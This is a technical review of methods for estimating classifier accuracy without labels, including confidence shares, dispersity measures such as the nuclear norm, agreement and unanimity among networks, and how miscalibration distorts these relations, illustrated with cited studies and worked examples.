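More accurate networks were usually better calibrated among undistilled XCiTs, a type of transformer, but almost always worse calibrated among RegNetYs, which are convolutional. The three largest families in the table have weak correlations, although Galil and colleagues describe strong correlations, whether positive or negative, as typical of families. Some of the strongest correlations in the study come from families of only four networks. With four networks, the rankings by accuracy and calibration would match or be exactly reversed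 one time in twelve by chance.

The XCiT rows also show that these correlations can depend on how the networks were trained, not only on their architecture. Distillation nearly removed the correlation between accuracy and calibration and reversed the sign of the correlation between accuracy and AUROC.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found a similar structure in 180 networks from 16 families. Before temperature scaling, several families overlapped on a plot of calibration error against classification error. After scaling, each family followed its own trend, and in most families the larger networks were more accurate but had a higher calibration error. At any given accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family based on ResNet, and changing the size of a BiT network did not close the gap.

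Although calibration error and the confident share are different measures, two families with different calibration at the same accuracy are also likely to have different shares of predictions above a common confidence cut-off. A plot that pools the families can then be misleading. The table shows two invented cases, each with two families of three networks. All shares and accuracies are in percent.

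| | Family A: share → accuracy | Family B: share → accuracy | Pearson's correlation within each family | Pearson's correlation when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 40 → 70, 50 → 75, 60 → 80 | 70 → 70, 80 → 75, 90 → 80 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Case 2 | 40 → 62, 45 → 60, 50 → 58 | 80 → 82, 85 → 80, 90 → 78 | −1 | 0.93 |

In case 1, accuracy rises by exactly half a point for each point of share within each family. But the line fitted to all six networks has a slope of only 0.11, because family B has a larger share than family A at the same accuracy. In case 2, accuracy falls as the share rises within each family. The pooled correlation is high only because family B is both more confident and more accurate than family A.

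The share of highly confident predictions can therefore correlate with accuracy strongly enough across a mixed pool to be useful for choosing between families, but still favor the wrong network within a family. Someone comparing three sizes of the same transformer needs the correlation within that family, which the rank correlations of 0.7 to 0.99 on the mixed ImageNet pool don't provide.

### Confident networks that predict only a few classes

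A network can be confident while putting nearly every input into the same few classes. Deng and colleagues call the spread of predictions over the classes "dispersity" and note that it often falls after a distribution shift, when the features of the new inputs form a few large clusters that don't line up with the source classes.

They compared twelve label-free measures. Six use only confidence: average confidence, average negative entropy, ATC, the difference of confidences, average energy and MaNo, which normalises the raw scores and averages the fourth powers of the results. Two, ClassEntropy and class transport distance, use only dispersity. ClassEntropy is the entropy of the average prediction, and class transport distance measures how far the predicted labels are from an even spread across the classes.

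The remaining four combine confidence and dispersity. Information maximisation (IM) subtracts the average entropy of individual predictions from ClassEntropy. COT is a transport distance computed from full probabilities instead of labels. SoftmaxCorr, which Tu and colleagues introduced, uses a table of how much probability the predictions place on each pair of classes together. It measures how closely that table resembles one in which no two classes mix and each class is as common as a vision-language model estimates.

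The fourth, and the most successful overall, is the nuclear norm. Put the predictions in a matrix $P$ with one row for each of the $n$ inputs and one column for each of the $k$ classes. The nuclear norm $\|P\|_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which describe how much the rows vary in independent directions and how large they are. Deng and colleagues divide it by its largest possible value:

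$$N = \frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}.$$

The following invented example has many inputs from four equally common classes. "Certain" means that one class gets practically all the probability.

| Predictions | Highest possible accuracy | Average confidence | ClassEntropy | IM | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, spread evenly over four classes | 100% | 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1 |
| Certain, split evenly between two classes | 50% | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
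| Certain, always the same class | 25% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 for every class, always labelled as the first | 25% | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.25 |

The confident share is 100 percent in each of the first three rows, although the highest possible accuracy falls from 100 to 25 percent. ClassEntropy differs across those rows, but it gives the last row's network, whose predictions are uncertain, the same value as the best network. IM and the nuclear norm give their highest value only to predictions that are both certain and spread across the classes.

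A network can have a perfect value of $N = 1$ and an accuracy of zero, for example if it confidently calls every cat a dog, every dog a fox, every fox a wolf and every wolf a cat. The nuclear norm also cannot be read directly as an accuracy, since it is 0.71 in the row where accuracy cannot exceed 50 percent. Converting it to an accuracy requires a line fitted on labelled datasets.

Deng and colleagues first tested how straight that line is for one network at a time. Some of the $R^2$ values on their stretched axes are below. The bird images come from CUB-200, which covers 200 species.

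| Network | Corrupted data | Average confidence | ATC | Class transport distance | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ImageNet | 0.970 | 0.977 | 0.868 | 0.991 |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 0.963 | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.995 |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 0.543 | 0.409 | 0.918 | 0.967 |
| ResNet-50 | Birds | 0.861 | 0.851 | 0.967 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-101 | Birds | 0.533 | 0.461 | 0.966 | 0.987 |

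For ViT and DenseNet-121, the share of predictions above a fitted confidence cut-off (ATC) was almost perfectly linear in accuracy on these axes. For ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, a line accounted for only 41 percent of the variation on the same images. Architecture alone doesn't explain the poor fit, because the linear fit for the same ConvNeXt reached 0.982 on another set of corruptions, which use the depth of the scene to imitate effects such as fog and motion blur. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 belong to the same family and differ mainly in their number of layers, but ATC was much less linear for ResNet-101.

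The nuclear norm had an $R^2$ of at least 0.964 in all 16 combinations of network and data in the study. But on the depth-based corruptions, ATC had a higher $R^2$ for all five networks tested.

They then ranked networks on one test set at a time, adding 90 vision-language models to their 180 ImageNet networks. They used as many CIFAR-10 networks as the 2024 study, and smaller pools for other tasks. Many of the networks and test sets are the same as those Tu and colleagues used, so the similar results of the two studies don't independently confirm each other. The table gives Spearman correlations, with the sign of the transport distance reversed so that higher is always better.

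| Test set | Average confidence | ATC | ClassEntropy | Class transport distance | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newer photographs | 0.709 | 0.994 | 0.483 | 0.506 | 0.939 |
| ImageNet-A, hard photographs | 0.754 | 0.828 | −0.554 | −0.211 | 0.839 |
| CINIC, images in the CIFAR-10 classes | 0.651 | 0.949 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.727 |
| CIFAR-10, strong noise | 0.049 | 0.220 | 0.810 | 0.959 | 0.939 |
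| Camelyon17, tumour slides | 0.192 | 0.111 | 0.581 | 0.572 | 0.772 |
| iWildCam, animals in 182 classes | 0.912 | 0.835 | −0.415 | 0.827 | 0.876 |

Noisy CIFAR-10 images are the clearest case in which confidence failed and dispersity worked. This pattern suggests, but does not prove, that noise made some networks put most images into a few classes without lowering the networks' confidence.

Dispersity has a weakness too, because the right spread of predictions depends on how common each class is. On ImageNet-A and iWildCam, where some classes are much more common than others, ClassEntropy ranked the networks partly in reverse. Average confidence did better than the nuclear norm on iWildCam. The researchers scored the iWildCam networks by macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally, so those results aren't strictly about accuracy.

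To study class balance separately, Deng and colleagues made versions of corrupted ImageNet in which the rarest class had between 10 and 80 percent as many images as the most common one. They fitted lines for a ViT on balanced data and checked whether the unbalanced datasets stayed close to those lines. Average confidence and the difference of confidences remained reliable at every level of imbalance. The combined measures became less reliable once the rarest class fell below 40 percent of the most common, and the two dispersity measures did poorly throughout.

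Averaged over the ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and remaining tests, the rank correlation was 0.883 for the nuclear norm, 0.760 for ATC and 0.656 for average confidence. ATC averaged 0.942 on ImageNet, slightly ahead of the nuclear norm's 0.935, but only 0.551 on the remaining tests, which include the tumour slides and animal photographs. Deng and colleagues attribute this drop to cut-offs that no longer fit after a large change in the data. Adding dispersity therefore helped mainly where the fitted cut-offs had stopped working.

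Tu and colleagues split SoftmaxCorr into a part that measures certainty and a part that measures diversity to see whether both contribute. On CINIC, the certainty part had a rank correlation of 0.643 with accuracy, the diversity part 0.543, and the full measure 0.821. On one version of the newer ImageNet photographs, the correlations were 0.619, 0.551 and 0.921.

All these measures need a probability for every class, which a language model doesn't directly provide when it writes out a solution. *NEX* (2026) ranks variants of language models by which neurons become active as they reason. Across 20 combinations of a model series and a benchmark, its score correlated more strongly with accuracy than did the answers' length, their entropy or the average log-probability of their words. Using more than 40 to 60 unlabelled problems barely improved the ranking.

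## Unanimous votes among networks and repeated runs

Calculating the unanimous share requires only the voters' predicted labels, so it works even for models that give no usable probabilities. The voters can be networks with different architectures, several training runs of one architecture, or repeated answers from a single model.

### Unanimity, pairwise agreement and the majority

Suppose five networks label four photographs as cat or dog, and their votes split 5–0, 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. The unanimous share is 50 percent. Pairwise agreement, the chance that two networks picked at random choose the same label, is 75 percent, since all ten pairs agree on each of the first two photographs, six on the third and four on the fourth. Agreement with the majority is 85 percent, because 17 of the 20 votes match the label most networks chose. Studies report all three measures, so an "agreement" of 85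 percent is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

Adding voters lowers the unanimous share but need not change pairwise agreement. If the votes are independent given the input, and each matches the input's usual label with probability 0.95, five voters all choose that label on 77 percent of inputs and ten do so on 60 percent. With two possible labels, pairwise agreement is 90.5 percent in both groups.

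Some formulas for average disagreement also pair each network with itself, and these pairs can never disagree. Kim, Hodgkinson and colleagues prove in *How many classifiers do we need?* that the expected average for $N$ networks is then $1 - 1/N$ times its limit for a very large group. If the limit is 10 percent, the expected average is 8 percent with five networks and 9 percent with ten. Dividing by $1 - 1/N$ corrects for this.

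The unanimous share has no such correction, because it depends on how the disagreements are spread over the inputs. When they are concentrated on a few inputs, the number of networks hardly affects the share. Suppose the networks always agree on 90 percent of inputs and choose between two labels at random on the rest. The average vote still matches the usual label with probability 0.95, but five networks are unanimous on 90.6 percent of inputs and ten on 90.0 percent.

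### Networks learn the same examples first

Disagreements between real networks are concentrated in this way. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and recorded, for each image, the fraction of copies that labelled it correctly. After a few passes through the training data, most of these fractions were close to 0 or 1, whereas most would have been close to the average accuracy if the copies had learned independently. As training continued, images moved from the group near 0 to the group near 1. Once a network had learned an image, it rarely misclassified it again.

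Networks with different architectures learned images in a similar order. Hacohen and colleagues gave each image a higher score the earlier the networks learned it. The scores from two groups of ResNet-50s had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the much older AlexNet, although AlexNet made almost twice as many errors. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn and then learned others.

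This could make the unanimous share rise with accuracy, because the images that networks learn join the group that they all label correctly. But the copies of ResNet-50 also tended to choose the same labels when they were wrong, so clustering produces unanimous errors as well as unanimous right answers.

The shared order depended on the data as well as the networks. It largely disappeared when 100 networks learned to classify artificial striped patterns, and disappeared completely when the researchers randomly shuffled the labels of real photographs. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in an order that correlated only weakly (0.35) with the networks' order. Hacohen and colleagues suggest that the order comes from the way neural networks discover structure in natural data.

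### When a unanimous answer must be right

Under strict assumptions, unanimity guarantees a correct answer. In *On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) assume that the training labels contain no mistakes and that one rule in a fixed set labels every input correctly. The classifier discards the rules that conflict with the training data and answers a new input only when all the remaining rules give it the same label. The correct rule always remains because it never conflicts with the training data, so any unanimous label must be correct.

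For example, suppose a component fails above some unknown temperature. It survived tests at 20 and 30 degrees and failed at 60 and 90. Every threshold between 30 and 60 degrees fits these results. These thresholds all predict survival below 30 and failure above 60, but they disagree in between, so the classifier abstains there. If new temperatures are spread evenly from 0 to 100 degrees, the unanimous share is 70 percent. Someone who picks a threshold of 45 will be right for 85 to 100 percent of them, depending on the true threshold. Here the unanimous share is a lower limit on the accuracy of every rule that fits the data, but it doesn't determine that accuracy.

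Trained networks don't meet these assumptions. Real labels contain mistakes, and perhaps no available network is right on every input. The set of networks that fit the training data is also so large that hardly any vote would be unanimous if all of them voted. Hacohen and colleagues trained networks to 100 percent training accuracy on randomly shuffled labels, and networks that flexible could probably fit the real training labels while giving a new input almost any label. A practical group contains perhaps five or fifty networks from that set, all trained in similar ways. They will agree much more often, but they may all be wrong.

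### Disagreement between two runs

A simpler method needs only two networks. In *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, Jiang and Baek (2022) describe training one architecture twice on the same data with different random seeds, then counting how often the two networks disagree on unlabelled test inputs. This disagreement rate could in principle be anything from zero to twice the average error rate, but in their experiments it was close to the error rate. This held for ResNets, VGG networks and fully connected networks on several image datasets, including MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also held whether the runs differed in their starting weights, the order of the data or the training sample.

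The explanation involves calibration, but of the group's votes instead of one network's probabilities. A group is calibrated in this sense if, among the inputs that 70 percent of training runs label as cats, 70 percent really are cats. Take two classes and the inputs on which a fraction $q$ of runs choose the first class. Two runs picked at random disagree on such an input with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the group is calibrated, a fraction $q$ of these inputs belong to the first class, so a random run is wrong with probability

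$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

The two probabilities are equal at every $q$, so their averages over all inputs are also equal. With $q = 0.9$, both are 18 percent. If the group is not perfectly calibrated, its calibration error limits how much expected disagreement and expected error can differ.

The proof concerns the average over all possible training runs. Jiang and Baek observed that a single pair was enough in practice because disagreement varied very little from pair to pair, but they could not fully explain why it varied so little.

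The result can be extended to unanimity. With three runs and two classes, every split vote is 2–1, and two of the three pairs disagree. Pairwise disagreement is therefore two thirds of the fraction of inputs without a unanimous vote. If $U_3$ is the unanimous share and the group is calibrated, average accuracy is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}U_3.$$

This is a straight line, but the unanimous share is lower than the accuracy except when both are 100 percent. For example, a unanimous share of 85 percent corresponds to an accuracy of 90 percent. With five runs, the relationship is no longer a single line, because a 4–1 split has four disagreeing pairs and a 3–2 split has six. An accuracy of 90 percent can then correspond to any unanimous share from 75 to about 83 percent.

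Jordan (2023), in *Calibrated Chaos*, measured disagreement between runs of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. After 128 passes through the training data, two networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19 percent of test images. Multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 was enough to produce 5.14 percent disagreement. The average error was similar, at 5.6 or 6.2 percent depending on how the training images were altered, but Jordan measured it after 64 passes. Overall accuracy barely changed between those runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points.

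Jordan also explains why the runs in a calibrated group have to disagree. If they all made the same predictions, each chosen label would have 100 percent of the votes, and the group would be calibrated only if it never made a mistake. By the same reasoning, a very large calibrated group would always be right when unanimous, so unanimous errors in a large group are evidence that its votes are not calibrated.

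Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this condition tends to fail when an estimate of the error is most needed, because they found that a group's calibration can get worse as disagreement increases. Checking the calibration on new data requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. The original measurements still stand, but the theory can't guarantee that the estimate is accurate on a new dataset. Jiang and Baek themselves trained and tested networks on combinations of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and found that disagreement still matched error for many, but not all, of the combinations.

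### Errors that networks share

How well agreement estimates accuracy depends on whether the networks make the same mistakes. For a tested network $f$ and a second network $h$ with two classes, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$A_f - G = e_h(1-2e_f) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov},$$

where $A_f$ is the tested network's accuracy, $G$ is the agreement between the two, $e_f$ and $e_h$ are their error rates, and Cov is the covariance of their errors, which is positive when they err together more often than chance would predict. The right-hand side simplifies to $e_h - 2P(\text{both wrong})$.

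In an invented example with four inputs, the tested network and the second network are each right on three inputs in both cases.

| Input | Tested network | Second network, case 1 | Second network, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | right |
| Agreement with the tested network | | 100% | 50% |

Agreement is 25 points above the tested network's accuracy in the first case and 25 points below it in the second. It equals accuracy when half of the second network's errors are on inputs that the tested network also gets wrong. Independent errors overlap less than this, so two networks that are each independently wrong on 10 percent of inputs agree on only 82 percent, which is below their 90 percent accuracy.

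In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) show how much this overlap can vary. They trained 50 networks for each combination of four architectures and five kinds of medical image. Within each combination, the networks started from the same ImageNet-trained weights, except in the last layer, where the starting weights were random. The table gives their results for EfficientNet-B2, in percent.

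| Images | Disagreement between two networks | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Abdominal CT | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Retinal scans | 4.7 | 11.9 |
| Breast ultrasound | 10.6 | 11.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 2.7 | at least 16.4 |

The disagreement rate was lower than the error rate on all five tasks. The two rates were close on breast ultrasound, where the two-class formula implies that two networks shared about 54 percent of their errors. On chest X-rays, where the networks made yes-or-no predictions about five conditions, they must have shared more than 90 percent of their errors. Ranking the tasks by agreement also did not rank them by accuracy, since the X-ray networks had the second-highest agreement and the lowest accuracy.

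The share of images on which all 50 networks agreed varied even more. On blood cells, 50 ConvNeXt networks were unanimous on 98.8 percent of images, close to their average accuracy of 99.2 percent. On breast ultrasound, 50 EfficientNet-B2 networks were unanimous on only 50 percent of images, 38.5 points below their average accuracy of 88.5 percent.

Lockfisch and colleagues also compared 50 copies of a small EfficientNet with 50 copies of a larger one, which tests whether the unanimous share rises with accuracy within a network family. The changes below are in percentage points.

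| Images | Change in average accuracy | Change in unanimous share |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Abdominal CT | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| Retinal scans | +4.4 | +9.9 |
| Breast ultrasound | +4.4 | +12.8 |
| Chest X-rays | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The two large improvements in accuracy, on retinal scans and breast ultrasound, came with large increases in unanimity. On the other three tasks, accuracy and unanimity moved in opposite directions. The unanimous share could therefore have identified the better size for the first two tasks, but it would have been misleading on the other three, where size made little difference to accuracy. The breast ultrasound figures are rough because the test set has only 156 images.

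The researchers then built groups of two, five and ten networks that gave an answer only when all members agreed. Larger groups answered for fewer images but generally got a larger share of those right. On chest X-rays, many errors remained whatever the group's size, because abstaining removes only the errors on which the members disagree.

The common starting weights may partly explain why these networks shared so many errors. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) found that networks in the same basin made the same mistakes more often than networks in different basins. Two networks are in the same basin if the training objective does not rise much along the straight line between their weights. Training from shared pretrained weights can keep networks in one basin, although Lockfisch and colleagues did not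 test whether their networks were in the same one.

Networks can also agree when every label available to them is wrong. Hacohen and colleagues tested their 27 copies of ResNet-50 on photographs of indoor scenes from classes that were not in the training data. The copies agreed with each other more than they would have by choosing labels at random.

Votes alone do not show which side of a split is right. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 75 percent of classifiers always choose label 1 and 25 percent always choose label 2. Average accuracy is 75 percent if label 1 is always correct, 50 percent if each label is correct half the time, and 25 percent if label 2 is always correct. Pairwise disagreement is 37.5 percent in all three cases.

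One remedy is to train the other networks to disagree with the tested network where it is probably wrong. Chen and colleagues train a group of networks and mark every input on which the group's majority vote differs from the tested network's prediction. They then train a new group on the training data plus the marked inputs, labeled by the majority vote, and repeat the process. They estimate accuracy as the fraction of inputs left unmarked at the end. The labels for the marked inputs don't have to be right, as long as they make the new networks disagree with the tested network where it is wrong.

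The estimation error depends on how the group of networks is built. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the error averaged 14.9 points for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, but 2.2 points for networks trained to represent source and target images similarly. The ranking reversed on wildlife photographs, where some animals are much more common than others and the proportions change between datasets. There, the error was 1.5 points with random starting weights and 3.5 with matched representations.

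### Agreement on the line

Another approach uses labelled source data to correct for the gap between agreement and accuracy. It builds on the finding that, under many distribution shifts, networks' source and target accuracies lie on a straight line on probit axes. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when accuracies follow such a line, the source and target agreement rates of pairs of networks lie on nearly the same one. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the line can be fitted without knowing any target accuracy.

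To estimate a network's target accuracy, one first measures how often each pair of networks agrees on source data and on target data. Writing $G_S$ and $G_T$ for these two rates, one fits a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(G_T) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(G_S) + b.$$

The network's source accuracy $A_S$, which does require labels, then goes into the same formula:

$$\hat{A}_T = \Phi\bigl(a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_S) + b\bigr).$$

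For CIFAR-10 and a newer set of test photographs, CIFAR-10.1, the fitted agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A source accuracy of 95 percent has a probit of 1.645, which the line maps to about 1.20, an estimated target accuracy of 88.6 percent. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9 percent.

A second version also uses the tested network's own agreement with the others on the target data. For every pair of networks, it uses their agreement and source accuracies to calculate the average of their target probits. It then finds the individual accuracies that best fit all these averages, which requires at least three networks.

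The next table compares this second version with using agreement directly as the estimate of accuracy. The $R^2$ values are for straight-line fits on probit axes, and the estimation errors are in percentage points.

| Target data | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, agreement | Error using the line | Error using agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another newer set | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 5.42 |
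| ImageNet, newer photographs | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.45 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.974 | 0.974 | 1.32 | 2.57 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 8.99 |
| Tumour slides | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 7.35 |

The line gave lower errors than agreement alone on all eight datasets, though ATC was slightly more accurate than either on the newer ImageNet photographs and the snow images. Baek and colleagues used 50 networks for ImageNet and at least 150 for each of the other shifts, including many types of convolutional network and vision transformers. Pairs of networks with different architectures fell on the same line as pairs that shared an architecture. This is unusually good evidence that the relation holds across architectures, but the relation is between source and target results,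 so two architectures with the same agreement on target data may still differ in accuracy.

On tumour slides and wildlife photographs, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely. Users can see this from the agreement rates alone, so they know the estimate may be poor. But they can't see from those rates whether the accuracy line has a different slope. On CIFAR-10.2 both relations were almost perfectly straight, but the slope was 0.839 for agreement and 0.768 for accuracy. For a network with 95 percent source accuracy, the two lines are four points apart on the target data.

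The lines for agreement and accuracy also matched only for neural networks. For random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and several other methods, agreement was sometimes linear, but its slope and intercept did not match those for accuracy.

Someone with only one network can use versions saved during its training as the group. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this method estimated accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 with an average error of 2.19 points over the course of training. For a ResNet-50 on the newer ImageNet photographs, the error was 3.61 points.

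### Crash reports

Only some studies report how often different models all agree. Bhagat, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Accuracy is Not Agreement*, used five language-processing models to decide whether police crash reports described accidents at intersections. All five gave the same answer in 83 percent of cases, and their combined answers were 85 percent accurate. One pair of figures, however close, isn't enough to tell whether unanimity rises with accuracy.

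The figures for unanimous votes also can't come from the same reports as the models' main results. In the main test, the best model was right on 83.0 percent of reports and the worst on 58.4 percent. These two models must have disagreed on at least 24.6 percent of the reports, so all five could have been unanimous on at most 75.4 percent. The 83 percent unanimity rate probably comes from a separate sample of 50 reports that four traffic experts also read.

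The labels came from coded fields in the crash records, and the experts' answers matched them on only 49 to 67 percent of the sample. Some of the models' supposed errors may therefore have been errors in the records.

### Repeated answers and shared biases

Repeated answers from one language model differ from votes by separately trained networks. If the answers are independent, the chance that all twelve agree is about 89 percent when the model gives its most probable label a probability of 0.99, 54 percent at 0.95 and 7 percent at 0.8. The share of inputs with unanimous answers therefore behaves much like the share of highly confident predictions, but with a gradual cut-off instead of a sharp one. A model set to always return its most probable answer would give the same answer every time on every input, regardless of its accuracy.

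In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) tested consistency within a model and agreement between models. They showed Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini eye-test charts made up of 61 letter Es and asked which way each one pointed. On four of the charts, every letter pointed the same way. They ran each model in a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode, and the accuracies of the eight combinations ranged from 43.0 to 97.0 percent.

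All four models gave the same answer on 31.8 percent of letters in fast mode and 43.8 percent in reasoning mode. Their average accuracy rose from about 70 to 83 percent. The unanimous share rose with accuracy but was almost 40 points below it in both modes. The comparison is approximate because the unanimity figures come from one operator's sessions and the accuracies from up to three operators.

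Agreement with the consensus, the most common answer across all models, modes and operators, tracked accuracy much better. Wasif and colleagues calculated this agreement for each of the eight combinations, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.998. The two values were often nearly equal. Gemini in fast mode, for example, matched the consensus on 44.2 percent of letters and was right on 43.0 percent.

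This result is easy to explain, because a model's agreement with the consensus can differ from its accuracy only on letters that the consensus gets wrong. If the consensus is nearly always right, the two are nearly equal. Each combination also helped form the consensus it was compared with, which raised its agreement slightly. The correlation comes from eight points on one simple task, so it is weak evidence about tasks on which the consensus is often wrong.

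One chart shows why a correct consensus may not be evidence of skill. Every letter on it pointed right, the usual direction for an E, and all the models did well on it. But when Grok and Gemini misread letters on other charts, they tended to answer "right". A model that always answered "right" would have scored perfectly on this chart, so agreement there could come from a shared bias as easily as from reading the letters.

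Consistency within a model was even less informative. In fast mode, Gemini gave every letter on a chart the same direction in 96 percent of trials with single-direction charts, but its overall accuracy was 43.0 percent. The other three models were at least 98 percent consistent in that mode, with accuracies from 64.1 to 97.0 percent.

Repeating the test did not expose the errors either. Claude in fast mode gave the same main answer for each single-direction chart, regardless of who ran the test or which of two prompts they used. On the chart of upward-pointing letters, it answered "down" and got none right. Claude had read every letter on that chart correctly when researchers sent it earlier through the programming interface.

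## How miscalibration breaks the relation

The share of highly confident predictions can change while accuracy stays the same, because a network's confidence can change without changing its predicted labels. Suppose a two-class network gives its chosen class a raw score 2 points above the other. Its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.881. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap to 4 and raises the confidence to 0.982, so the prediction crosses a cut-off of 0.9 with its label unchanged.

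With two classes, a confidence above 0.9 requires a gap of more than about 2.2 between the logits. If five predictions have gaps of 0.5, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5, the confident share is 40 percent. Changing the temperature to 0.5 raises the share to 80 percent, and changing it to 2 lowers the share to 20 percent, but accuracy stays the same. A line fitted to predict one network's accuracy from its confident share could therefore be badly wrong for another network that differs only in temperature.

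Refitting the cut-off solves this problem when there are two classes. If three of the five predictions are right, a cut-off of 0.85 accepts the three with the largest gaps. At a temperature of 0.5, a cut-off of 0.97 accepts the same three, because confidence still rises with the gap.

With more classes, confidence depends on several rivals. Let $r_k$ be the probability of rival class $k$ divided by the probability of the chosen class. At temperature $T$ the confidence is

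$$c = \frac{1}{1+\sum_k r_k^{1/T}},$$

so a temperature of 0.5 squares every ratio. This explains why Kuboyama's two images, with probabilities of (.60, .39, .01) and (.55, .23, .22), swapped places at that temperature. The first image has one strong rival, with a ratio of 0.65, which squaring reduces to 0.42. The second has two weaker rivals, whose ratios of 0.42 and 0.40 shrink to 0.17 and 0.16. Refitting the cut-off can't undo such a swap.

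### How training changes confidence

Networks usually learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. In the two-class example, raising the confidence from 0.881 to 0.982 lowers the loss on a right prediction from 0.127 to 0.018 but raises it on a wrong one from 2.127 to 4.018. The higher confidence reduces the average loss only if fewer than about 5.4 percent of such predictions are wrong. A large network can eventually label nearly all its training examples correctly, so more training keeps raising its confidence, even if it makes many more mistakes on new data than on those examples.

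Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 and found that, late in training, its loss on test images got worse while its test error fell from 29 to 27 percent. Its probabilities were becoming less reliable even as its accuracy improved. A line fitted to earlier versions of the network would probably overestimate the accuracy of later ones.

Guo and colleagues also varied the size of a ResNet, first changing its depth with 64 filters per layer, then its width with 14 layers. Larger networks tended to make fewer errors but had a much higher calibration error. They also varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in a 110-layer ResNet. Calibration kept improving as they increased the penalty well past the value that gave the best accuracy. These experiments show that changing one training setting can move confidence and accuracy by different amounts, though Guo and colleagues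 do not claim that they establish the causes of miscalibration.

Label smoothing pushes confidence down. It replaces the usual training target of 1 for the correct class with $1-\lambda+\lambda/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, and gives every other class $\lambda/K$. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.1$, the target for the correct class is 0.91. If a network matched its targets exactly, all of its predictions on the training data would count as highly confident at a cut-off of 0.9, and none would at 0.95.

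*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reports that smoothing reduced calibration error about as well as temperature scaling did. Minderer and colleagues argue that smoothing only makes a network less confident, as a temperature would, but by an amount that isn't chosen to suit the network. They recommend training without it and fitting a temperature afterwards. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks for *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* and similarly found that adjustments to training, such as label smoothing, were unnecessary if one recalibrated the network later.

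The training data matter too. Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 after damaging the data for half of its 100 classes. In one experiment, they gave each image in those classes a 30 percent chance of receiving a random label. In another, they kept only a tenth of those classes' images. They ran each experiment five times and measured the results on undamaged test images, grouped by true class.

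| Training data for the class | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | 68.9 | 62.7 |
| Clean labels, same network | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| A tenth of the images | 39.6 | 72.8 |
| All the images, same network | 84.1 | 90.9 |

Noisy labels made the network underconfident, while having few training images made it very overconfident. Zhao and colleagues explain the noise result with a two-class model. If 10 percent of the training labels are wrong, the model learns a confidence of 0.9, even if it is always right on clean test data. A network trained on few images can fit them all and become highly confident, but it learns less that helps with new images.

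The slopes also differ greatly between the two kinds of damage. Accuracy falls by about half a point for each point of confidence lost between the clean and noisy classes, but by about 2.5 points between the full and reduced classes. These figures are for average confidence, but they suggest that a relation learned from networks with noisy training labels would not hold for networks with too little data.

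### From overconfident to underconfident architectures

Much of neural networks' reputation for overconfidence comes from Guo and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, they found that the average confidence of LeNet-5, an old five-layer network, was close to its accuracy, with a calibration error of 4.85 percent. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but overconfident, with a calibration error of 16.53 percent. Comparing the two networks at the same confidence cut-off is therefore risky, because the ResNet's share of highly confident predictions could exceed LeNet-5's by much more than its accuracy does.

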